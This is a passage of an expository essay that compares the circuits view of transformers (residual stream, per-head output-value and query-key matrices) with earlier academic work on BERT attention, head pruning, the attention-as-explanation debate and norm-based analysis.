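# Independent academic routes to linear and vocabulary-space views of transformer internals

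## The parts of a transformer and the circuits view of them

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers in the model's weight matrices, but it doesn't explain what those numbers do.

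Two groups of researchers worked on that problem between 2019 and 2022. Academic researchers in natural language processing studied what Google's model BERT and its relatives represent and how their attention behaves, in a literature nicknamed BERTology. The circuits programme, which began on vision models at the online journal Distill and continued on language models at the AI company Anthropic, tried to reverse-engineer networks into mechanisms that a person can follow. Its basic description of the transformer, the circuits view, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021). Several ideas in that paper have close counterparts in academic work of the same years. Comparing the two can show which of the paper's claims people outside the programme also reached, and may help show whether the claims needed the programme. The comparison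 first requires an account of the parts of a transformer and of exactly what the paper claimed about them.

### One token's path through the layers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 of them. For the token $w_i$ at position $i$, the model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the position:

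$$x_i = e(w_i) + p_i$$

This vector has $d$ entries, 512 in the original transformer's base model and 768 in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. Each layer changes the vector, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. A layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward layer.

Attention is the only place where information passes between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, 8 in the original model and 12 in BERT-base. Head $h$ multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

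$$q_i = W_Q^h x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K^h x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V^h x_j$$

These are short vectors, with 64 entries in both models. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The shares $a_{ij}$, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each $i$. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores give the softmax very small gradients, so the head divides the scores by the square root of the key length $d_h$. The head's result is the weighted average of the values, $r_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The layer then joins the results of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$.

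(Many academic papers write token vectors as rows and put the matrix on the right, a convention that Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in the course notes *Formulation*, warn is confusing for mathematicians. The content is the same.)

The feed-forward layer, or MLP layer, treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $f$ is a simple non-linear function. In the original model it replaces negative numbers with zero. The inner vector is usually four times as long as $x$, so BERT-base has 3,072 inner units, or neurons, in each layer. One can write the same formula neuron by neuron. If $k_u$ is the row of $W_1$ that belongs to neuron $u$, and $v_u$ the matching column of $W_2$, then

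$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u f(k_u \cdot x + b_u)\, v_u + b_2$$

Each neuron compares the input with its key vector $k_u$ and adds a multiple of its value vector $v_u$ to the output. The names are confusing because attention also has keys and values, which are different objects.

Neither sub-layer replaces the hidden state. The model adds the sub-layer's output to its input, $x + F(x)$, which is the residual connection. It also applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts:

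$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Where the normalisation sits turns out to matter a great deal for what follows. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two usual arrangements:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

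The original transformer and BERT use post-norm. GPT-2 and most later large models use pre-norm to make training more stable, with one more normalisation at the end. Xiong and colleagues found that a post-norm translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when training began at the full learning rate, and about 34 when the rate rose gradually from near zero. Pre-norm models did not need this gradual increase.

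After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so their model used each token's row both to embed the token at the input and to compute its logit at the output.

BERT and OpenAI's GPT models share nearly all of this machinery but differ in what they predict. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the token positions at random, replaced the tokens in most of them with a mask marker, and trained the model to predict the original token from the final hidden state at each chosen position. BERT can therefore attend both to the left and to the right. GPT predicts the next token, so each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model enforces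 this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-base the same size as the first GPT to compare the two, and described the architectures as almost identical apart from this restriction. As a result of the different training tasks, a hidden state in BERT ends as a prediction of the word in its own position, while in GPT it starts as one word and ends as a prediction of the next.

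### The claims of the framework paper

The framework paper concerns GPT-style models. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the models' computation in equivalent forms that are better suited to human reading than to running on a graphics processor. They did not claim that most of the mathematics was new.

Their starting point is that the hidden state is a running sum. In a pre-norm model the vector at position $i$ after $L$ layers equals

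$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}_i^l \right)$$

that is, the embedding plus everything that any layer has added since. Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from it by a linear map and adds its output back by another, so a later layer can pick up what a much earlier one put there. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives a set of "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however many layers lie between. Room in the channel is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by cancelling what earlier layers had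 added.

Attention heads, on this view, are independent of one another and simply add their outputs to the stream. The usual formula hides this, because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies the whole stack by one matrix. But the output matrix has exactly as many columns as the stack has entries, so one can cut it into blocks of columns, one block $W_O^h$ per head. In BERT-base this cuts a 768-by-768 matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns. Then, by the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

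$$W_O \begin{pmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^H \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^H \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r_i^h$$

Suppose two heads output the single numbers 2 and 3, and one row of the output matrix is (5, 7). The stacked calculation gives 5·2 + 7·3 = 31. Adding the heads' separate contributions, 10 and 21, gives exactly the same result. Stacking is preferable on a computer only because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

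Once each head has its own output matrix, it splits into two parts. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$W_O^h r_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h \, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h\, x_j$$

The value and output matrices occur only as the product $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$, and the query and key matrices only as $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$. The query-key matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix determines what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two are independent with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

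The split between where a head attends and what it outputs predicts a particular kind of mistake. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the word it copies from affects the two choices separately. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

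The logits in turn expand into a sum over paths. With no layers at all, the model is just $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and the best it can do is to learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of attention and no feed-forward layer, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U\, e(w_i) + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h \; W_U W_{OV}^h\, e(w_j)$$

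The direct path goes from embedding to unembedding, and each head adds a path that passes through it. Every path begins and ends at tokens, so one can in principle read the weights as tables of token pairs, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 each table has 2.5 billion entries. With two layers of twelve heads, there are 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. Researchers outside Anthropic had written down sums over paths before.

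The last claim is that heads in different layers compose. A head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. If an earlier head has changed the values, the pair works like one head with output-value map $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Changes to the queries or keys alter where the later head attends, which no single head can reproduce. To measure composition, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices of two heads and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. In their two-layer model, heads composed mainly through keys. This composition produced the induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. They later corrected the diagram behind this analysis because of a bug in their matrix library. The corrected version kept the main finding but showed more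 composition than they had first reported, with two of the induction heads also depending on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

This analysis covers only a small part of a real transformer. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had only attention layers, and at most two of them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which also contains a feed-forward layer, and feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this gap a major weakness and reported much less success with neurons than with attention heads. They noted in an appendix that multiplying the last feed-forward layer's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows how each neuron affects the logits, but they did not pursue the idea. The academic work on feed-forward layers therefore does not duplicate anything the framework paper worked out in detail.

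### Two senses of "linear"

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". "Linear" can mean two things, and switching between the two meanings makes an argument about transformers flawed.

One meaning is additive structure, in which the hidden state is a sum of terms that each belong to an identifiable part of the model. This follows from the architecture, so it holds however the model is trained. Layer normalisation is the exception, because its divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. For a single input, one can record $\sigma$ and treat it as a constant, and the normalised vector then splits exactly into contributions from each term. But removing one term changes $\sigma$, which rescales all the others.

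In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 Small, first with layer normalisation's divisor held fixed and then by removing the head's output and normalising again. The two results differed by 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant divisor, the discrepancy fell to zero. The same change to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, raised prediction loss by only about 0.03. These models can therefore predict nearly as well without the division, but ignoring it in an ordinary model can lead to large errors in estimating each head's effect.

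The simple formula for $x_i^L$ above also depends on where the model normalises. In a pre-norm model, the sum runs unbroken from the embedding to the final normalisation. BERT normalises the sum itself twice in every layer, so 24 times in BERT-base, and the formula does not hold. One can still split the hidden state into terms, but only by recording every divisor along the way and rescaling the terms each time. Much of the academic work was on BERT and had to deal with this. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes Peri-LN, an arrangement in some recent models that normalises each sub-layer's output as well as its input. Whole sub-layer outputs still add up, but splitting them into heads or neurons again depends on a divisor.

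Even where the sum is exact, it supports weaker conclusions than the phrase "deeply linear" suggests. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, illustrates this by adding a vector $v$ to the stream at a middle layer. The final hidden state does not simply shift by $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. The sum has the same form as before, but many of its terms have changed. According to the note, additivity therefore does not guarantee in advance that methods that decode a middle layer as if it were the last one will work, and such methods have to be judged by their results.

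That much seems right. The note's further claim, that a network without residual connections is just as linear in this sense, is less convincing. The reasoning is that one can write such a network's latest state as a sum in which the most recent layer has weight 1 and all earlier layers have weight 0. But a sum with only one non-zero term does not help anyone trace an output to its sources, whereas in a transformer every layer's contribution has weight 1 and one can follow it directly to the logits. Additivity lets one account for these direct effects, but not predict how later layers will respond.

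The other meaning of "linear" is that a model represents a concept, such as tense or sentiment, as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that adding a vector along that direction makes a text more past-tense or more positive. The formulas above do not imply this, so it has to be tested by experiment in each model. A model with an additive stream could instead encode a concept in the length of a vector, or in a curved arrangement that no single direction captures. Residual connections may well make directions easier to learn, as the note also allows. The additive formula is true of the architecture whatever the model has learned, so evidence for directions does not confirm it.

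### The sum over heads before 2021

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) wrote multi-head attention as a sum over heads, each with its own output matrix, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, which appeared in May 2019, thirty-one months before the framework paper made the same claim. They noted in a footnote that this form is equivalent to the stacked version, and their attention scores already contain the product of query and key matrices, $W_q^\top W_k$. In November 2019, Shazeer (2019), one of the inventors of the transformer, described the head outputs in *Fast Transformer Decoding* as passing through separate projections and then being added together. Ahmed, Keskar and Socher (2017) had come close in *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation*. They gave each head its own output matrix but sent each result through a feed-forward network before adding them up. Because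 that network is non-linear, theirs was a new architecture and not a rewriting of the old one.

These researchers wanted the formula for purposes other than reading a model's weights. Shazeer was trying to make text generation faster, and Ahmed and colleagues wanted better translations. Michel and colleagues wanted to remove heads, and the sum made that simple because they could multiply each term by 0 or 1 and measure the effect on performance. In the encoder of a translation model, the part that processes the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and in four of those cases the translations improved. The value and output matrices are next to the same sum in Michel and colleagues' formula, but it was Elhage and colleagues who multiplied them together and asked what the product does.

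The algebra takes one line, so more than one group probably noticed it. An early date for an equation therefore does not settle much by itself. For each of the other claims, we need to find out who outside the circuits programme had the mathematics and whether they used it to explain what a trained model computes.

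## What attention weights show about BERT

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to look at. A head computes one for every pair of tokens, and a plot of them over a sentence can look much like a grammar diagram. So researchers studying what BERT had learned about language compared its attention weights with the relations that linguists mark in texts. Most of the main studies appeared in 2019, more than two years before the framework paper.

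### Matching heads to grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on about 1,000 random Wikipedia passages. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) report in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the released data contain 992 sequences, averaging 122 tokens, with a maximum of 128. Each sequence consists of two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each passage yields 144 tables of attention weights.

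Some heads depend mainly on position. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, on average, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about a tenth of it.

To test for grammar, Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal articles with dependency annotations, which link each word to the word it depends on. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, and took the other word with the largest attention weight as its prediction for a given word. Many grammatical relations hold between neighbouring words, so a head could score well just by attending to the next word. They therefore compared each head with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

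| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

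Determiners and direct objects are among the relations that BERT's heads handle best, which is striking because nobody had trained BERT on grammar. But no single head comes close to parsing a whole sentence. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads. For 61% of words, it correctly identified the word they depend on grammatically. This rose to 77% when the classifier could also use ready-made word vectors to decide which heads to rely on. The same classifier reached only 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights, so most of this information comes from BERT's training.

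In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five visual patterns and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Depending on the task, at most 32% to 61% of the maps had the irregular pattern that might reflect linguistic structure. The others mostly showed attention to neighbouring tokens, to the special tokens, or to all the words of one sentence.

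Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, such as linking "sell" to the buyer and the goods. In 473 annotated sentences, 2 of the 144 heads tended to do this. They then disabled each head by making it attend equally to every token, and accuracy did not fall on any of their seven language-understanding tasks. A head can evidently track a relation that the model does not need for the task.

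### The separator token

BERT's largest attention weights go to the separator tokens, which have no meaning. Clark and colleagues found that these tokens receive more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, the two separators would get 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues preferred the explanation that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when the head has nothing to contribute. This fits head 8-10 well, where direct objects attend to their verbs and words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. The separator could also be collecting a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read, but then heads should attend broadly over the paragraph when they update the separator. More than 90% of their attention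 from that position goes to separators.

They tested the idea by computing how much BERT's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, the same layer where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients are very small for the separator. Since a head's result is $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient equals

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} \cdot v_j$$

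The right-hand side contains the value vector $v_j$, which a table of weights leaves out. A small gradient may mean that the separator's value vector is short, or that it points in a direction that hardly affects the prediction. Clark and colleagues did not distinguish between these cases. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured the vectors and found that the separator contributes little despite its large weights.

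The no-op explanation has held up well since then. GPT-style models show the same pattern with the first token of the text, which receives almost 80% of the attention in Meta's largest Llama 3 model, according to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). If the cause is that weights must add up to 1, relaxing that rule should remove the effect. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes a modified softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1, which cut the first token's share from 65% to 3.3%. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a proof for a simple task in which a head should act only when a trigger appears. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token everywhere else.

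But the explanation that Clark and colleagues rejected for BERT applies elsewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes no-op tokens, whose values are close to zero, from broadcast tokens, whose values have ordinary length and carry content to many positions. The two can look alike in a plot of attention weights.

### How many heads a model can lose

If heads have separate roles, removing one should damage what it does and little else. Michel, Levy and Neubig tested this with their sum over heads, $\sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, in which $\mathrm{Att}_h(x) = W_o^h \sum_i \alpha_i^h W_v^h x_i$ is the full output of head $h$. Few heads mattered when removed singly, but that is a weak test, because another head may do the same job. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important by this score:

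$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

The product inside estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output were removed. Removing up to about 20% of a translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, did not noticeably hurt performance, but removing more reduced it sharply. Some layers were far more sensitive than others. Reducing any one layer of BERT to a single head had no significant effect, but doing the same to the translation model's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered its BLEU score of 36 by at least 13.5 points.

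In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined which attention heads remain after pruning. They studied translation models with 48 encoder heads and identified three roles among the heads that mattered most to the output. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads identified grammatically related words at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

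To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. In a model trained on film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to disappear, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads in every role.

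These figures look hard to reconcile with the 20% of Michel and colleagues. They differ partly because Voita and colleagues removed only encoder heads in these experiments, while Michel and colleagues removed heads throughout the model. But when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the heads in the encoder alone, their model fell from 36 BLEU to about 30, a far greater loss than 0.15. The comparison is rough because their model was larger and translated into French, but retraining probably explains most of the gap. Voita and colleagues retrained the model while removing heads, and the functions of some remaining heads changed. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntactic relations as other heads disappeared. The result shows how few encoder heads translation needs, but not that the other 38 were unused in the original model. Removing heads without retraining is a better test of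 that.

Kovaleva and colleagues even found that some heads lowered BERT's accuracy. On every task they tried, they could raise accuracy by making a single head attend equally to all tokens. The best choice of head gained 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Doing the same to every head in the first layer gained 3.2 points on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the best results out of many attempts, some on small datasets, so part of the gain may be luck.

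### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meanwhile researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. It was common to highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for an output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected, and one can set out their case as follows:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
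2. If they faithfully explain it, then very different weights would have led to a different prediction.
3. In trained models, the weights agree only weakly with other measures.
4. Very different weights often lead to the same prediction.
5. Therefore the weights do not faithfully explain predictions.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion, and so are 2 and 4.

Jain and Wallace mainly tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They tested no transformers. For premise 3, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement, and between attention and deletion about 0.30. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the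 correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM lowered the correlation because its vector for one word already contains information about others. BERT may have the same problem, since every attention layer mixes the hidden states further.

For premise 4, they shuffled the attention weights at random, and often the prediction barely moved. Then, for each text separately, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. However, when a model had correctly found signs of diabetes in a hospital record, changing its attention did change the answer, probably because a few words decide such cases.

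Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing and did not dispute premises 1 and 3. They rejected premise 2, because a prediction can have more than one explanation and finding a second does not disprove the first. They also thought the test of premise 4 was too easy. For an average film review, the model combines 179 weights into a single number, so many combinations give the same result. Jain and Wallace had also changed the weights independently of the parameters that compute them. A real alternative would require a trained model that produces the other weights across a whole dataset.

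They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this cost less than one point of F1, an accuracy measure, so attention was hardly needed there and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For hospital records without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
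- They trained a rival model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. On film reviews, the rival scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902 with clearly different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found.
- They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a rival model.

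The third test supports Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that it should give pause to anyone looking for one true explanation in the weights. The fourth shows that trained weights are not arbitrary, since they identify words useful even to a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. I think Jain and Wallace have the better case on faithfulness, if only because the argument from premises 1 and 3 went unanswered.

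Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. This is a fair answer, but it limits what their results can show. For example, they showed that head 8-10 finds direct objects, but not whether any prediction depends on it.

### What a weight leaves out

Few researchers now treat raw attention weights as an explanation on their own. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone ranking input words by importance should use methods built for that purpose, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses transformers under the heading "Attention Is Not Enough". *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) acknowledges that people still widely use the weights for debugging. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that researchers in the circuits tradition also still present attention patterns, but more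 often back them with causal tests.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly changed the attention weights of four language models, raising attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model performed no differently, and the other two showed mixed or slightly harmful effects. Dangal and Shakya had checked the increase only over short distances, so the result is weaker evidence about longer ones. They concluded that these tokens matter more for what their hidden states contain than for how much attention they receive.

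The algebra of a head shows why this can happen. What head $h$ adds at position $i$ because of token $j$ is

$$a_{ij}^h \, W_{OV}^h \, x_j$$

and the studies of attention maps recorded only the first factor. In the terms of the circuits view, they examined the effects of the query-key map and ignored the output-value map. Clark and colleagues had the missing part in front of them, since they define a head's output as a weighted sum of values, but they analysed only the weights. The removal experiments do include the whole product, and they established that one can treat heads as separate units, some with roles that a person can name. But they reduce each head's effect to a change in a test score. For head 8-10, we know that a direct object attends to its verb. Neither kind of experiment reveals what the head copies from the verb, or which predicted words become more likely as a result.

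## Attention output as a sum of transformed vectors

To include the missing factor, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in April 2020 to compare tokens by the length of the whole vector that each one adds to a head's output. They called this norm-based analysis. It rests on some short algebra that gives the same description of a head as the circuits view.

### From weights to vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues write vectors as rows, to the left of the matrices. With $W_O$ for one head's block of the output matrix, the head's output is

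$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v(x_j)\Big) W_O, \qquad v(x) = x W_V + b_V$$

Here $b_V$ is a bias, a learned vector that the model adds to every value. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum. The weight $a_{ij}$ is a single number and stays in front:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v(x_j)\, W_O = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

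The output is now a sum with one term per token. The size of each term is $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$, where the bars denote Euclidean length.

Suppose a head attends to a separator with hidden state (0, 1) and a verb with hidden state (1, 0), both of length 1. Suppose also that $f$ has no bias and multiplies the first entry of a vector by 4 and the second by 0.5.

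| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Weight times $f(x)$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Verb | 0.2 | (4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |

The head's output is (0.8, 0.4). The separator has four times the verb's weight but contributes half as much.

### The same map as in the circuits view

Without the bias, $f(x)$ is $x W_V W_O$, or $W_O W_V x$ with vectors as columns. This is the output-value map $W_{OV}$ that Elhage and colleagues described 20 months later. In an appendix, Kobayashi and colleagues append a 1 to every vector, so that $f$, bias included, becomes multiplication by two slightly larger matrices. Elhage and colleagues used the same method to justify leaving biases out of their equations.

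The value bias creates a problem for the norms. Because the attention weights add up to 1, it contributes the same vector, $b_V W_O$, wherever the head attends. Kobayashi and colleagues ignored another bias, which the layer adds after summing its heads, reasoning that a fixed vector is irrelevant to how tokens affect one another. That reasoning also applies to $b_V W_O$, yet it remains inside $f$ and changes every norm. Keeping it makes sense for measuring whether a head outputs anything at all, but less sense for measuring what a particular token added.

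The product of the two matrices also predates April 2020. Michel and colleagues had already written them side by side. In August 2019, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, stacked the transformed vectors of a whole passage into a matrix $T$ and wrote a head's output as $AT$, where $A$ holds the attention weights. They asked whether the output determines the weights. In BERT-base it often doesn't, because each value vector has only 64 entries, so $T$ has a rank of at most 64. For a passage of 128 tokens, there are then at least 63 independent ways to change the weights at one position while keeping their sum at 1 and the output the same. Jain and Wallace had found such alternative weights by searching for them in LSTMs, and Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved that they exist in transformers. The proof doesn't show that the model's own queries and keys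 could produce them.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, merged the value and output matrices into one matrix per head. They proved that an attention layer with enough heads can perform any convolution, the central operation in older vision networks. In the proof, each head attends to one fixed neighbouring pixel, and its merged matrix supplies the convolution's weights for that pixel. They also wrote the attention scores using the product of the query and key matrices. Both merged matrices in the circuits view's account of a head therefore appeared about two years before the framework paper, which cites this work for the link with convolution.

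### The query-key product

A year after the first of these papers, researchers were also studying the query-key product in its own right. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, asked whether different heads look for the same features, and explained why comparing their query matrices, or their key matrices, cannot answer this. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(W_Q R)(W_K R)^\top = W_Q R R^\top W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

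So two heads can have very different query and key matrices and still compute identical attention scores. Only the product of the two matrices is meaningful on its own, which is also a good reason to use products in the circuits view.

Cordonnier and colleagues found that in BERT-base, the product of a single head's query and key matrices was not low-rank on average. But when they combined all the heads in a layer, a third of the dimensions captured almost everything, so the heads must be using many of the same features. They then built an attention layer whose heads share query and key dimensions, which made the query and key matrices four times smaller at the same accuracy.

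They also worked out what biases do to the scores. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score before scaling is

$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + (\text{terms that are the same for every } j)$$

Adding the same value to the score for every $j$ doesn't change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect. The second term depends only on the attended token, so it could make a head attend more to a default token, such as the separator, whichever word the head is updating.

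Earlier work treated the query-key product as one matrix. Cordonnier and colleagues, who wanted a smaller model, wrote $W_{QK}$ for the stack of all the heads' products. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the query-key product by the embedding matrix on both sides to see which words attend to which.

### Norms in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT-base and the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. They first checked whether $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ varies enough to matter. Its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.22 across the heads, so a typical norm lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times its head's average. The coefficient was 0.12 in the least variable head, while the longest transformed vector in the most variable head was 13 times as long as the shortest.

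Most of this spread comes from the map $f$. The lengths of the hidden states entering a head have a coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because layer normalisation has just evened them out. In every head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, $f$ stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

An average spread of 22% is modest, and if it were random it would seldom change which tokens matter most, since attention weights can differ by far larger factors. What makes it important is that for some tokens the norm is low exactly where the weight is high. These are the rank correlations between the two:

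| Token | Correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Clark and colleagues left open whether the separator's vector is short or only points in a harmless direction. The figure for the separator shows that it is short. In most heads, a large weight on the separator accompanies a small vector norm, and the two largely cancel.

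*One Token Is Enough* (2026), on diffusion language models, shows why attending to such a token amounts to a no-op. The argument uses only the fact that a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together:

$$\lVert y_i \rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

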